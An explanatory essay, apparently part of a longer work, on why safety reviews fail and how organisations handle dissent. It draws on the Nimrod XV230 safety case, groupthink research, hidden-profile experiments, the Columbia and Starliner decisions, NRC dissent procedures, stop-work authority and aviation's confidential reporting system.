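Sometimes the assignment given to reviewers already contains the preferred answer. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident.

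Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct in the lower fuselage. The manufacturers had created the hazard in three stages, installing the original duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979, and adding a permanent in-flight refuelling system in about 1989. The bay where the fire started had no fire suppression.

BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's original manufacturers, carried out the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2004. The Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

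Haddon-Cave found that these people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that they set out to demonstrate the aircraft's safety from old design documents rather than to look for gaps. The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the permanent refuelling system did not exist for more than half of that time.

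BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73, the fire hazard from the duct, was in both categories. For many of the open hazards, BAE had only vaguely recommended further work. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how much was missing.

The Ministry's team signed off the reports without reading them carefully. It later assessed the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base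 had no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

A hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, which gave one more chance to reconsider. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call". At the time, the Ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% over about five years, one of several pressures he described in the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*.

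Motivated reasoning explains only part of this. If Haddon-Cave was right about the handover meetings, BAE's staff deceived their customer. QinetiQ's representatives never looked at the evidence, so they did not judge it by a lax standard. BAE apologised for failings in applying its internal procedures but maintained that the cause of the accident would "never finally be determined".

The Ministry team's decision to classify H73 as "Tolerable" is the best candidate for motivated reasoning. The team was short of money and needed the aircraft in service, and 30 years of flying gave the team a respectable justification. But that record might also have persuaded someone with no stake in the decision, so the objection from the 1970s applies here too. Haddon-Cave blamed "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism", and thought people had normalised the Nimrod's fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s.

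### Do safety cases invite confirmation?

Haddon-Cave also criticised how the armed forces used safety cases in general. He found that the people writing them tended to argue that equipment was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, so their conclusions became self-fulfilling. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies system safety, goes further. She argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will naturally look for supporting evidence, and that analysts should try to show that it is unsafe instead. If she is right, the assignment itself can produce confirmation bias, even in someone who does not care about the outcome. *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, testimony on the MIT Energy Initiative's site, describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it.

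Advocates of safety cases accept much of this but say the problem is how people write them. Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose work Haddon-Cave recommended, warned against the "apologetic safety case", in which authors explain away a design's faults because a redesign would be too expensive. He wanted someone to develop the argument and someone with the skill to challenge its assumptions. Kelly and his colleague John McDermid also thought that people writing a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", rather than that the system is safe, and identify where more work is needed.

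Other advocates require the people writing a case to list each reason their argument might be wrong, sometimes called a "defeater", and either answer it or leave it visibly open. This resembles the exercise that worked in the mock lawsuit. However, writers who want approval may choose objections they can easily answer, which would make the case more persuasive without making the system safer. The objections would be more useful if they came from someone who does not depend on the project.

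British regulators chose to improve safety cases rather than abandon them. The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), but rejected his proposal to rename safety cases "Risk Cases". The authority's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, now covers the failures in the Nimrod case and Kelly's list of traps, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation includes similar material in its guidance for inspectors.

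There is little direct evidence on which side is right. In 2020, *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* still treated how to gather and appraise evidence about the method as an open question. The experiments on lawsuits and company valuations make Leveson's concern plausible, but none tested safety engineers. Nimrod is weak evidence against safety cases as such, because a search for dangers would also have failed if BAE had concealed its gaps and nobody had read the reports.

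Leveson's alternative also has a weakness. If analysts look for dangers and find none, an operator may treat that as proof of safety, however brief the search was. A safety case at least puts the burden of proof on the operator, but that only helps if someone is prepared to reject an inadequate case. Neither the Ministry's team nor QinetiQ rejected the Nimrod's safety case, even though 40% of the aircraft's hazards were still open.

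## Groupthink and silence in meetings

Motivated reasoning can mislead someone who works alone, but organisations usually make their final safety decisions in meetings. The psychologist Irving Janis thought that belonging to a close group could make capable people less critical. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he used this idea to explain several American foreign-policy disasters, including the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961.

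### Janis's theory

Janis's *Groupthink*, an early draft of his argument, proposed that the friendlier and more close-knit a group is, the greater the danger that its wish to agree will displace critical thinking. He revised the theory in 1982, and *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) set out the revised version as a causal chain. The group must be cohesive, meaning that its members like each other and value belonging to it. Groupthink is then more likely if the group is cut off from outsiders, its leader promotes a preferred answer, it has no methodical procedure, or its members share a background and outlook. Stress also makes groupthink more likely, especially if members see little hope of a better solution than the leader's.

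Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members believe that they cannot fail and that their cause is moral, explain away warnings, and stereotype their opponents. They censor their own doubts, mistake silence for agreement, and put pressure on anyone who dissents. Some become "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information. As a result, the group considers too few options and objectives, searches poorly for information, and favours information that supports its plan. It does not reconsider the option it chose or the ones it rejected, and it makes no backup plan.

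Before the Bay of Pigs, President Kennedy's adviser Arthur Schlesinger wrote a memo opposing the invasion but raised only a few timid questions in the meetings. The president's brother Robert took him aside at a party and told him not to push his objections further. At the most important meeting, the president asked those present to vote one by one but did not call on Schlesinger.

Janis distinguished groupthink from fear. People who fear punishment withhold criticism deliberately, whereas people affected by groupthink have absorbed the group's norms and withhold it without meaning to. Schlesinger fits this definition poorly, since he knew what he thought. The psychologist Clark McCauley re-examined Janis's cases in 1989 and concluded that in two of them, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, some members had agreed in public but not in private.

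### How the theory has fared

The most ambitious test, *Assessing political group dynamics* (Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues, 1992), compared historians' accounts of ten decisions with profiles of an ideal groupthink group and an ideal careful one. Its results matched Janis's judgments on all seven cases he had classified, but not his suspicions of groupthink in two others, the attempts to rescue the crew of the ship Mayaguez in 1975 and the American hostages in Iran in 1980. The people who planned those operations had mostly deliberated carefully, and the results were still embarrassing. A disaster is therefore weak evidence of groupthink unless someone has also examined how the group reached its decision.

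Janis considered cohesion essential to groupthink, but studies have found little support for this. Tetlock, Peterson and their colleagues found only a weak link between cohesion and the pursuit of agreement. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed eleven laboratory studies and also found little support for the role of cohesion. In one of them, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups did. Janis himself had noted that people who feel accepted are less afraid to deviate. Marlene Turner and her colleagues, whose work Esser describes, suggested in 1992 that most experimenters had failed to create real cohesion because they had not made participants see themselves as a group. In their own experiment, members of the cohesive groups discussed what they had in common and wore group labels. These groups made poor decisions under threat, as Janis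 would expect, but their members censored themselves less.

There is much better evidence that the leader's behaviour matters. In several experiments, groups with a directive leader mentioned fewer facts or considered fewer solutions. Aldag and Fuller objected that this is nearly true by definition, since a leader who presses for one answer and discourages discussion will obviously leave other answers unexplored. Their objection weakens the case for Janis's theory, but someone who chairs a safety review still has good reason to encourage discussion and not press for one answer. Esser also found some evidence that groups do worse without a methodical procedure.

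Aldag and Fuller concluded that nobody had tested the whole groupthink model and that no study of any part of it had produced entirely consistent results. Experiments had used students and made-up problems, and case studies had mostly covered disasters. Esser and a colleague, for example, had coded 88 statements from the Presidential Commission's report on Challenger and found twice as many signs of groupthink as signs against it. They acknowledged they had no comparison group. Without the same count for a launch that went well, it is hard to know whether two to one is unusual.

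Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, tested the theory in companies. They surveyed 108 employees in 30 teams about a recent crisis and found that the symptoms of groupthink did not form a single syndrome. Pressure on dissenters, self-censorship and rationalisation went together, and teams with more of them had more flaws in how they made decisions (a correlation of 0.44). But teams that felt more invulnerable, moral and unanimous reported better results (a correlation of 0.47). The second finding is shaky because the three questions behind it did not reliably measure one thing, and teams may have remembered feeling confident because the crisis ended well. Still, it is a reason not to treat high morale as a warning sign.

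Even the Bay of Pigs now looks less like groupthink. Memoirs, oral histories and papers declassified since Janis wrote suggest that Kennedy judged his options mainly by their political consequences and wanted to avoid looking weak. *Ships in the Night* (Gleijeses, 2009) draws on declassified documents and interviews to argue that the CIA and the White House misunderstood each other. If so, better debate among Kennedy's advisers might not have saved the operation.

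### Facts that only one person knows

A meeting can also go wrong when nobody feels pressure to agree. Suppose three reviewers all know the same four facts in favour of a launch, and each also knows two facts against it that the others do not. If all the facts matter equally, each reviewer arrives favouring the launch by four facts to two, even though together they know six facts against it and only four in favour.

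| What a reviewer knows | For launch | Against launch |
|---|---|---|
| Before the meeting | 4 | 2 |
| After everyone has shared one of their two private facts | 4 | 4 |
| After everyone has shared everything | 4 | 6 |

Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because no member can see the better answer until they pool what they know. If polled at the start, the reviewers would all sincerely vote "go". Even if they shared half of their private facts, they would only reach a tie.

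Discussion favours facts that everyone already knows. Garold Stasser and William Titus, who introduced hidden-profile experiments in 1985, pointed out that a shared fact has more chances to come up because more people can mention it. If each of the three reviewers has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time, while a fact known to all three comes up about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). On average, the group would discuss 2.6 facts for launching and 1.8 against, even though nobody deliberately withheld anything.

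In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies. They found that groups discussed far more shared information than private information, and that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups did better when they discussed a larger share of their private information.

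Other experiments suggest that almost half of groups would fail even if their members shared all the relevant facts, because people judge new facts in light of the answer they already prefer. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) therefore argues that groups need to correct bias both in what they discuss and in how they process it. A chair could ask each reviewer for evidence before asking anyone for a recommendation, so that fewer people have a position to defend when they hear new facts.

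Experimenters design hidden profiles so that the private facts point to the right answer, but evidence in real organisations is not divided so neatly. Hidden profiles also explain little about the Challenger teleconference, where the engineers presented their main evidence and the managers overruled them.

### Silence from fear or futility

People sometimes withhold a fact they know is important. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard Business School, uses the term "psychological safety" for a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with each other, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, she found that teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help, seek feedback and discuss errors. The study does not show whether psychological safety causes this behaviour or results from it,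 since a team that discusses errors without unpleasant consequences will probably come to feel safer.

James Detert and Edmondson found in 2011 that employees also follow unwritten rules about speaking up. Many believed they should not embarrass the boss in front of others, go over the boss's head, or raise a problem without solid data or a solution. Employees who held these beliefs more strongly were more likely to stay silent, even after the researchers accounted for several other influences. A manager may therefore sincerely invite objections and hear none, because the staff learned these rules from previous bosses or in other jobs.

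The rule about solid data is particularly harmful in a safety review, because early warnings are usually incomplete and conclusive data may come only after a part has failed.

Other people keep quiet because they expect speaking up to achieve nothing. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson stopped arguing against the Challenger launch only when they saw they were persuading nobody. They needed some assurance that an objection could change the decision, and a promise not to punish them would have made little difference that evening.

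### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's external fuel tank 82 seconds after liftoff. According to a case study by NASA (2011), the piece was up to 27 inches (69 cm) long and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour. When Columbia returned on 1 February after 16 days in orbit, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people on board.

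NASA's original design rules did not allow the shuttle's external tank to shed foam that could endanger the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how managers gradually came to accept foam loss. After debris damaged Columbia's heat shield on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Investigators later found evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 flights for which they had images. With each safe landing, engineers and managers became more willing to treat the damage as something to repair between flights.

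The foam that hit Columbia came from a ramp near the struts that attach the shuttle to its tank. This ramp had shed foam on at least six earlier flights. After the first loss, in 1983, NASA closed the matter by repairing the shuttle's tiles, without mentioning a fix for the foam in its paperwork. After another in 1992, one office called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another did not consider it a safety issue. NASA did not notice two of the six losses until the Columbia investigation.

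In October 2002, two shuttle flights before Columbia's last, a chunk of foam from the same ramp dented a ring on one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the foam loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required NASA to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Senior shuttle managers declined and instead asked the tank project to find the cause, then let the deadline slip until after Columbia's planned return.

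The earlier safe landings were very weak evidence that losing foam from the ramp was safe. NASA knew of only four earlier losses. If each had carried a 50% chance of destroying the shuttle, there would still have been a 1 in 16 chance (0.5⁴) that all four flights landed safely. The earlier pieces of foam also had not all hit the shuttle in the same place or at the same speed.

Photo analysts noticed the strike on film the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. The chair of their group asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, to seek pictures of the wing from the military. After engineers formed a Debris Assessment Team to study the strike, two more requests went through other channels. In a passage reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the board counted these three requests and at least eight other "missed opportunities" to discover the damage.

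Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, which made decisions during the flight. On 22 January she looked for someone who formally required the pictures, found no one, and had the request to the military cancelled. The Debris Assessment Team did want them. One of its leaders, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email that day saying the refusal bordered on irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, and later said he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command.

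Without pictures, the engineers relied on a computer model that its designers had tested on much smaller debris. The foam that hit Columbia had about 400 times the volume of the pieces in those tests. On 24 January the engineers told a mission manager that their analysis did not show a threat to the crew, and explained how uncertain it was. He gave the Mission Management Team a short oral summary the same morning. Ham repeated the conclusion that there was no safety-of-flight issue, and the team moved on.

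### Which explanation fits

Vaughan's concept of normalisation of deviance best explains what the managers believed before the foam strike. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that they had become "conditioned over time" not to see foam as a danger, and its *History As Cause* (2003) applied the concept to both shuttle accidents. But the concept does not explain why the managers refused to have the wing photographed. A photograph would have cost far less than a delayed launch, and people who felt sure that the wing was sound could have used one to prove it.

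Production pressure and motivated reasoning probably contributed. NASA was trying to finish a section of the International Space Station by February 2004, and treating the foam as a danger would have delayed the flights needed to do so. During the mission, Ham called the existing argument for flying with foam loss "lousy" in an email, but she did not reopen the question for Columbia. She also said that little could be done about damage in orbit, which made the pictures seem pointless. The board later examined rescue and repair plans that might have saved the crew, so NASA should have checked this assumption properly.

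Groupthink fits less well. There is little sign that the Mission Management Team was especially close-knit, and it met only five times during the flight, although the rules called for daily meetings. Most members had not heard the engineers' doubts in any detail, so they could not have suppressed them. Only the best-supported parts of Janis's theory fit. The leader made her view clear, and the group did not follow a careful procedure.

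The doubts did not reach the managers, partly because of structural secrecy, as a long technical discussion was reduced to a brief summary when it was passed up to them. Rocha also deliberately kept silent, as his unsent email shows. According to *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, the board blamed organisational barriers that "stifled professional differences of opinion".

The burden of proof had also reversed, as it had before Challenger. Managers would not ask for pictures until the engineers showed that the wing was in danger, but the engineers needed the pictures to show it. If managers had been required to prove that the wing was sound, the engineers' uncertainty would have been a reason to take the pictures, and it would not have mattered much whether Rocha was brave enough to send his email.

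### Devil's advocates and pre-mortems

Janis recommended that at least one member of a group act as devil's advocate, arguing against the majority whenever the group weighs its options. He also wanted leaders to keep their preferences to themselves at the start, and groups to hold a "second-chance" meeting to air remaining doubts. He pointed out that Kennedy had changed his procedures between the Bay of Pigs and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when essentially the same advisers did much better.

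Experiments offer some support for assigning a critic. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's unchallenged recommendation. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports an experiment in which some facts were known only to individual group members. Groups with a devil's advocate again made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely. However, their members had more personal conflict, and the benefit may shrink when the private facts are harder to bring out.

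A critic who is only playing a part may be easier to ignore. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters. Sincere dissenters led the others to produce more and better solutions, even when the devil's advocate believed the position they were arguing. Nemeth's team judged people's ideas but did not test whether groups caught a dangerous mistake. Her finding is compatible with Schwenk's, since an assigned critic can be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one.

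A chair can't produce sincere dissent on demand but can look for it, as Bill Gerstenmaier did when he polled the teams in the second STS-119 review. An assigned critic also needs information. A devil's advocate on Columbia's Mission Management Team would have had to know that the engineers wanted pictures before asking why. NASA already had safety staff whose job was to challenge weak arguments, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) found that they often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence.

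In a pre-mortem, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. Doubters can speak up without opposing the leader, because the task is to find causes of failure. Klein wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, a figure that advocates of the technique often repeat.

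In a 1989 paper, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events and looked at the number and kind of reasons they gave. People who treated the outcome as certain gave more reasons, and more of them described specific actions. Whether they imagined the event in the past or the future made little difference by itself. The researchers did not measure whether the reasons were correct, so a longer and more concrete list could help a safety review, but it could also contain more wrong guesses.

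Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the pre-mortem in 2010 by asking students to evaluate a plan for handling a flu epidemic. It lowered their confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if a team is overconfident, but if the pre-mortem lowers confidence in good and bad plans alike, it would delay safe launches as readily as dangerous ones. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to give teams some plans with a known fatal flaw and some without, and count how often the teams stopped each kind.

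## Formal dissent, stop-work authority and confidential reporting

Since Rodney Rocha left his email about Columbia unsent, NASA has given its engineers a formal way to take disagreements to people above their managers. Other hazardous industries let anyone stop work, train junior staff to challenge their superiors, or collect confidential reports of mistakes.

### Formal dissent at the nuclear regulator

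Formal dissent is a recorded disagreement that an organisation must answer, and that the dissenter can appeal to a higher level if managers reject it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has two procedures for it. The NRC (2014) expects informal conversations to settle most disagreements, and employees can also ask to meet any manager, including the commissioners. If these discussions fail, which procedure applies depends on whether the agency has already taken a position.

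An employee who helps write or review a draft can refuse to endorse it by filing a "non-concurrence". The employee explains the objection in writing, a supervisor comments, and the manager responsible for the document must respond before issuing it.

Once the NRC has settled its position, an employee can file a "differing professional opinion". The head of the relevant office normally appoints a panel of three, including someone from a list the employee proposes. The panel reports to the office head, who decides and gives reasons. The employee can then appeal to the Executive Director for Operations, the most senior member of the NRC's staff. Employees may file these opinions anonymously, and the NRC's directive preserves their right to go to the Inspector General or Congress.

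Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that essential equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed with him, and the Executive Director rejected his appeal in 2014. Still, senior officials had to examine his argument and explain in writing why they thought the plant could keep running.

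The procedures are slow. The Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* found in 2000 that some cases had stayed open for years. In an internal NRC review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures, and the agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) still recommended faster decisions. If the plant keeps running in the meantime, a correct objection may be upheld too late to prevent an accident.

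Many employees also fear the consequences of filing. The 2000 audit found a strong belief among staff that filing would harm their careers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which only 15% of staff were willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion, and 53% said their co-workers would not use non-concurrence. In 2015, 13% said fear of reprisal would stop them from disclosing a suspected violation of the law.

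The Union is an advocacy group and a frequent critic of the NRC. However, Renee Pedersen, who had managed both procedures for years, thought the problem serious enough to write a 100-page study of reprisal. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) treated her study as confirmation of the Union's concerns. The Union's figures measure what employees expect rather than how often managers retaliate, but even a mistaken fear of reprisal can keep a valid objection out of a safety review.

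It is hard to tell how much the procedures improve decisions. Harrison pointed out that the number of filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. More objections might mean that staff trust the system more, or that managers are making worse decisions. Many of the people he interviewed would keep both procedures even if neither ever changed a decision, because they valued giving staff a formal hearing. To judge the procedures' effect on safety, the NRC would need to record how often an objection changed a decision and how often a rejected objection later proved right.

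### NASA's dissent path and Starliner

At NASA, a person can accept a decision, disagree but support it anyway, or file a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on and where they differ, then take the dispute to the next level of management. The dissenter can keep appealing, ultimately to the head of NASA. Specialists in engineering, safety and health, known as technical authorities, report through a separate chain of command, so their objections do not depend on managers responsible for the schedule.

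The first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, in June 2024, strained these arrangements. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the International Space Station. Astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams docked after recovering four of them, and engineers then spent weeks arguing about whether Starliner could bring the two home. NASA eventually sent it back empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule after 286 days in orbit instead of the planned eight to ten.

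The NASA Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) praised how NASA made this decision. The panel, which advises NASA and Congress, wrote that technical experts had an appropriate voice and that NASA had demanded proof of safety instead of making dissenters prove danger. It also thought that open retaliation for raising a safety concern at NASA was "exceedingly unlikely".

NASA's investigators interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers, for a report on Boeing's Starliner capsule that the agency released in February 2026. Some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe (*We failed them*, The Space Review). One interviewee said, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed" (*Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight*, Spaceflight Now, 2026).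 Others said that colleagues had berated safety engineers with their microphones on mute (*NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, Astronomy, 2026).

Technical authorities on Starliner felt that programme leaders undervalued or ignored their advice. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes the investigators as writing that it took "governance intervention" to get more analysis before the final decision. The discussions improved after Boeing changed some key personnel.

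The panel and the investigators may have disagreed because they had different evidence. Panel members sat in on readiness reviews and spoke to NASA's leaders, while the investigators also questioned engineers and quoted them anonymously. The two accounts are also partly compatible, since employees may have had little fear of losing their jobs but kept quiet because they expected managers to ignore them.

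NASA did reach the right decision. Another thruster failed during the empty capsule's descent, leaving no backup for one direction of control, and the loss of one more would have killed anyone on board. But NASA's dissent path was less useful than it looked on paper, because people were unsure who was in charge, and an engineer cannot easily appeal against a decision without knowing who has the power to make it. Boeing ran one management meeting, NASA ran a later one, and the panel had noticed the confusion. Roulette, a Reuters reporter, quotes an official who said there was no clear path for resolving conflict between the teams.

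Production pressure made this worse. In 41 of the 60 months before the flight, the official launch date was less than six months away, and NASA officials worried that Boeing might leave the programme if NASA pushed it too hard. NASA then took 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the advisory panel, argued that a prompt classification would have made it much clearer who had to decide. By September 2026, NASA did not expect astronauts to fly on Starliner again before 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

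### Stop-work authority

A formal appeal is too slow for someone on a drilling rig who thinks the well is about to blow out. Stop-work authority is the right, and often the duty, to halt an activity on safety grounds without asking permission. A worker tells the people nearby to stop, a supervisor makes the site safe, and a designated person decides when work can resume. Under rules the US offshore regulator issued in 2013, oil and gas operators must give this authority to everyone on an offshore facility and protect those who use it from reprisal.

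Workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig already had the right to stop work when BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. That evening, the crew had reduced the pressure inside the well to test whether it was sealed. A good seal should have kept the pressure at zero, but in the drill pipe it climbed to 1,400 pounds per square inch. According to the presidential commission on the spill, members of the crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid higher up supposedly pressed on the fluid below. They repeated the test on another pipe, saw no flow there and declared the well sealed, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still 1,400 pounds per square inch.

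The crew had noticed the warning and discussed it, but they convinced themselves that the well was safe. Fear of speaking up is therefore not the main explanation, and a right to stop work is of little use to people who see no reason to stop. The commission found that neither the industry nor the government had a standard procedure for carrying out or interpreting the test.

Workers who doubt that a job is safe may still hesitate to stop it. In August 2012, staff at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, tried to deal with a leaking pipe while the unit kept running. The pipe ruptured and a cloud of vapour engulfed 19 workers, all of whom survived. The US Chemical Safety Board found that some employees had been uneasy about continuing, but nobody used their stop-work authority to shut the unit down. With managers and firefighters already at the scene, a worker could easily have assumed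 that someone better informed had judged it safe to continue.

David Weber and colleagues took the title of their 2018 study of stop-work decisions from a worker's remark: "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done." Jop Havinga, Kym Bancroft and Andrew Rae argued in 2021 that workers seldom face a clear choice between stopping and continuing, and instead adjust the job as they go, perhaps by fetching another tool or waiting for a colleague. If that is typical, few formal stoppages could mean either that workers are afraid to stop or that they deal with hazards early.

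An automatic rule can stop work even if nobody is willing to object. A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when measurements such as power or pressure cross preset limits, whether or not the operators agree. A similar rule at Macondo might have required the crew to treat any lasting pressure in the drill pipe as a failed test and stop. Anyone who attributed the pressure to a "bladder effect" would then have had to persuade someone outside the crew before work resumed, putting the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue.

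Such rules cover only dangers that someone foresaw, and they can cause needless stoppages. They are also much weaker if people can ignore or waive them, as Lawrence Mulloy did with the launch constraint before Challenger. Most airlines require pilots to abandon a landing if the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise unstable at a set height. A Flight Safety Foundation project found that pilots did so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. The rule gives pilots no discretion, but it still depends on them to carry it out, even when they expect to land safely.

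### Speaking up across rank

On 27 March 1977, a KLM captain in Tenerife began his take-off in fog while a Pan Am jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear. The captain said it was, and the engineer did not press the point. The two aircraft collided, killing 583 people. After this and other accidents in which crews failed to use what they knew, NASA held a workshop in 1979 that led airlines to develop crew resource management.

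This training teaches junior crew members to get the captain's attention, state the problem plainly, propose an action and press harder if the captain does not respond. It teaches captains to ask for information and treat a challenge as part of the job. Crews practise in a simulator and then discuss with an instructor what each person noticed and said.

Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 evaluations of the training in 2008 and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour, and a medium effect on knowledge. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 20 hospital studies, Angela O'Dea and colleagues also found a large effect on behaviour, but too little evidence to tell whether patients did better. Eduardo Salas and colleagues had reviewed 28 evaluations in 2006 and could not establish whether the training prevented accidents.

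Airline accidents are so rare that even a large benefit from crew training would be hard to detect. Suppose an airline makes 500,000 flights a year and averages one serious accident per million flights. After it trains its crews, the chance of three years without a serious accident is 22% if the training does nothing and 47% if it halves the risk, so a clean record would be only weak evidence that the training worked. Combining many airlines gives more data, but over the decades in which they introduced the training, they also bought better aircraft and installed alarms that warn pilots of high ground.

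The behavioural evidence is still a good reason to use the training, because someone who speaks up gives the captain a chance to correct a mistake. But the training leaves the decision with the captain, as in the Tenerife accident.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

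The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports on the FAA's behalf. NASA had expertise in aviation but no power to punish pilots.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read each report and may phone its author for details. They return the part of the form that identifies the author, which serves as a dated receipt, and remove identifying details from the rest. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. They also add selected reports to a public database.

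The FAA will not use these reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also waives the fine or licence suspension for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and the FAA has not found them in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still investigate using other evidence and put a violation on the person's record, but the protection gives people a strong incentive to report a mistake quickly, before they know whether anyone else noticed.

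NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, and recently about 100,000 a year. These reports can show that a hazard exists and how it arises, but not how common it is, because people choose whether to report. Suppose that crews report 10% of 1,000 dangerous events in one year. The next year, safety improves and trust grows, and they report 30% of 600. Reports would rise from 100 to 180, although dangerous events had fallen by 40%. A manager who rewarded staff for fewer reports would encourage them to stop reporting.

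When a company runs its own hotline, the employer that receives a report also decides the reporter's pay and promotion. *Boeing safety 'disconnect' ripped in scathing report* (Koenig, 2024) described findings that Boeing employees who check the company's planes doubted they could raise problems without retaliation.

### Conditions for success

These mechanisms seem to work best when the people who use them are protected, someone has a duty to answer them, and someone who is not responsible for meeting the schedule has the authority to act. The evidence comes mostly from comparing cases, since nobody has run an experiment in which some organisations adopt a mechanism and others do not.

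| Mechanism | Protection | Duty to answer | Authority outside the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC's differing professional opinions | Formal, but many staff distrust it | A written decision, often slow | A panel, then the Executive Director |
| NASA's dissent path during Starliner | Retaliation unlikely, dismissal common | Unclear who had to decide | Separate technical authorities, but only intervention secured more analysis |
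| Stop-work authority on Deepwater Horizon | A formal right for everyone | Work must halt if someone uses it | None involved when the crew accepted the test |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Anonymity after processing, limited immunity | NASA reads every report, but the FAA need not act on it | NASA can warn others but cannot ground an aircraft |

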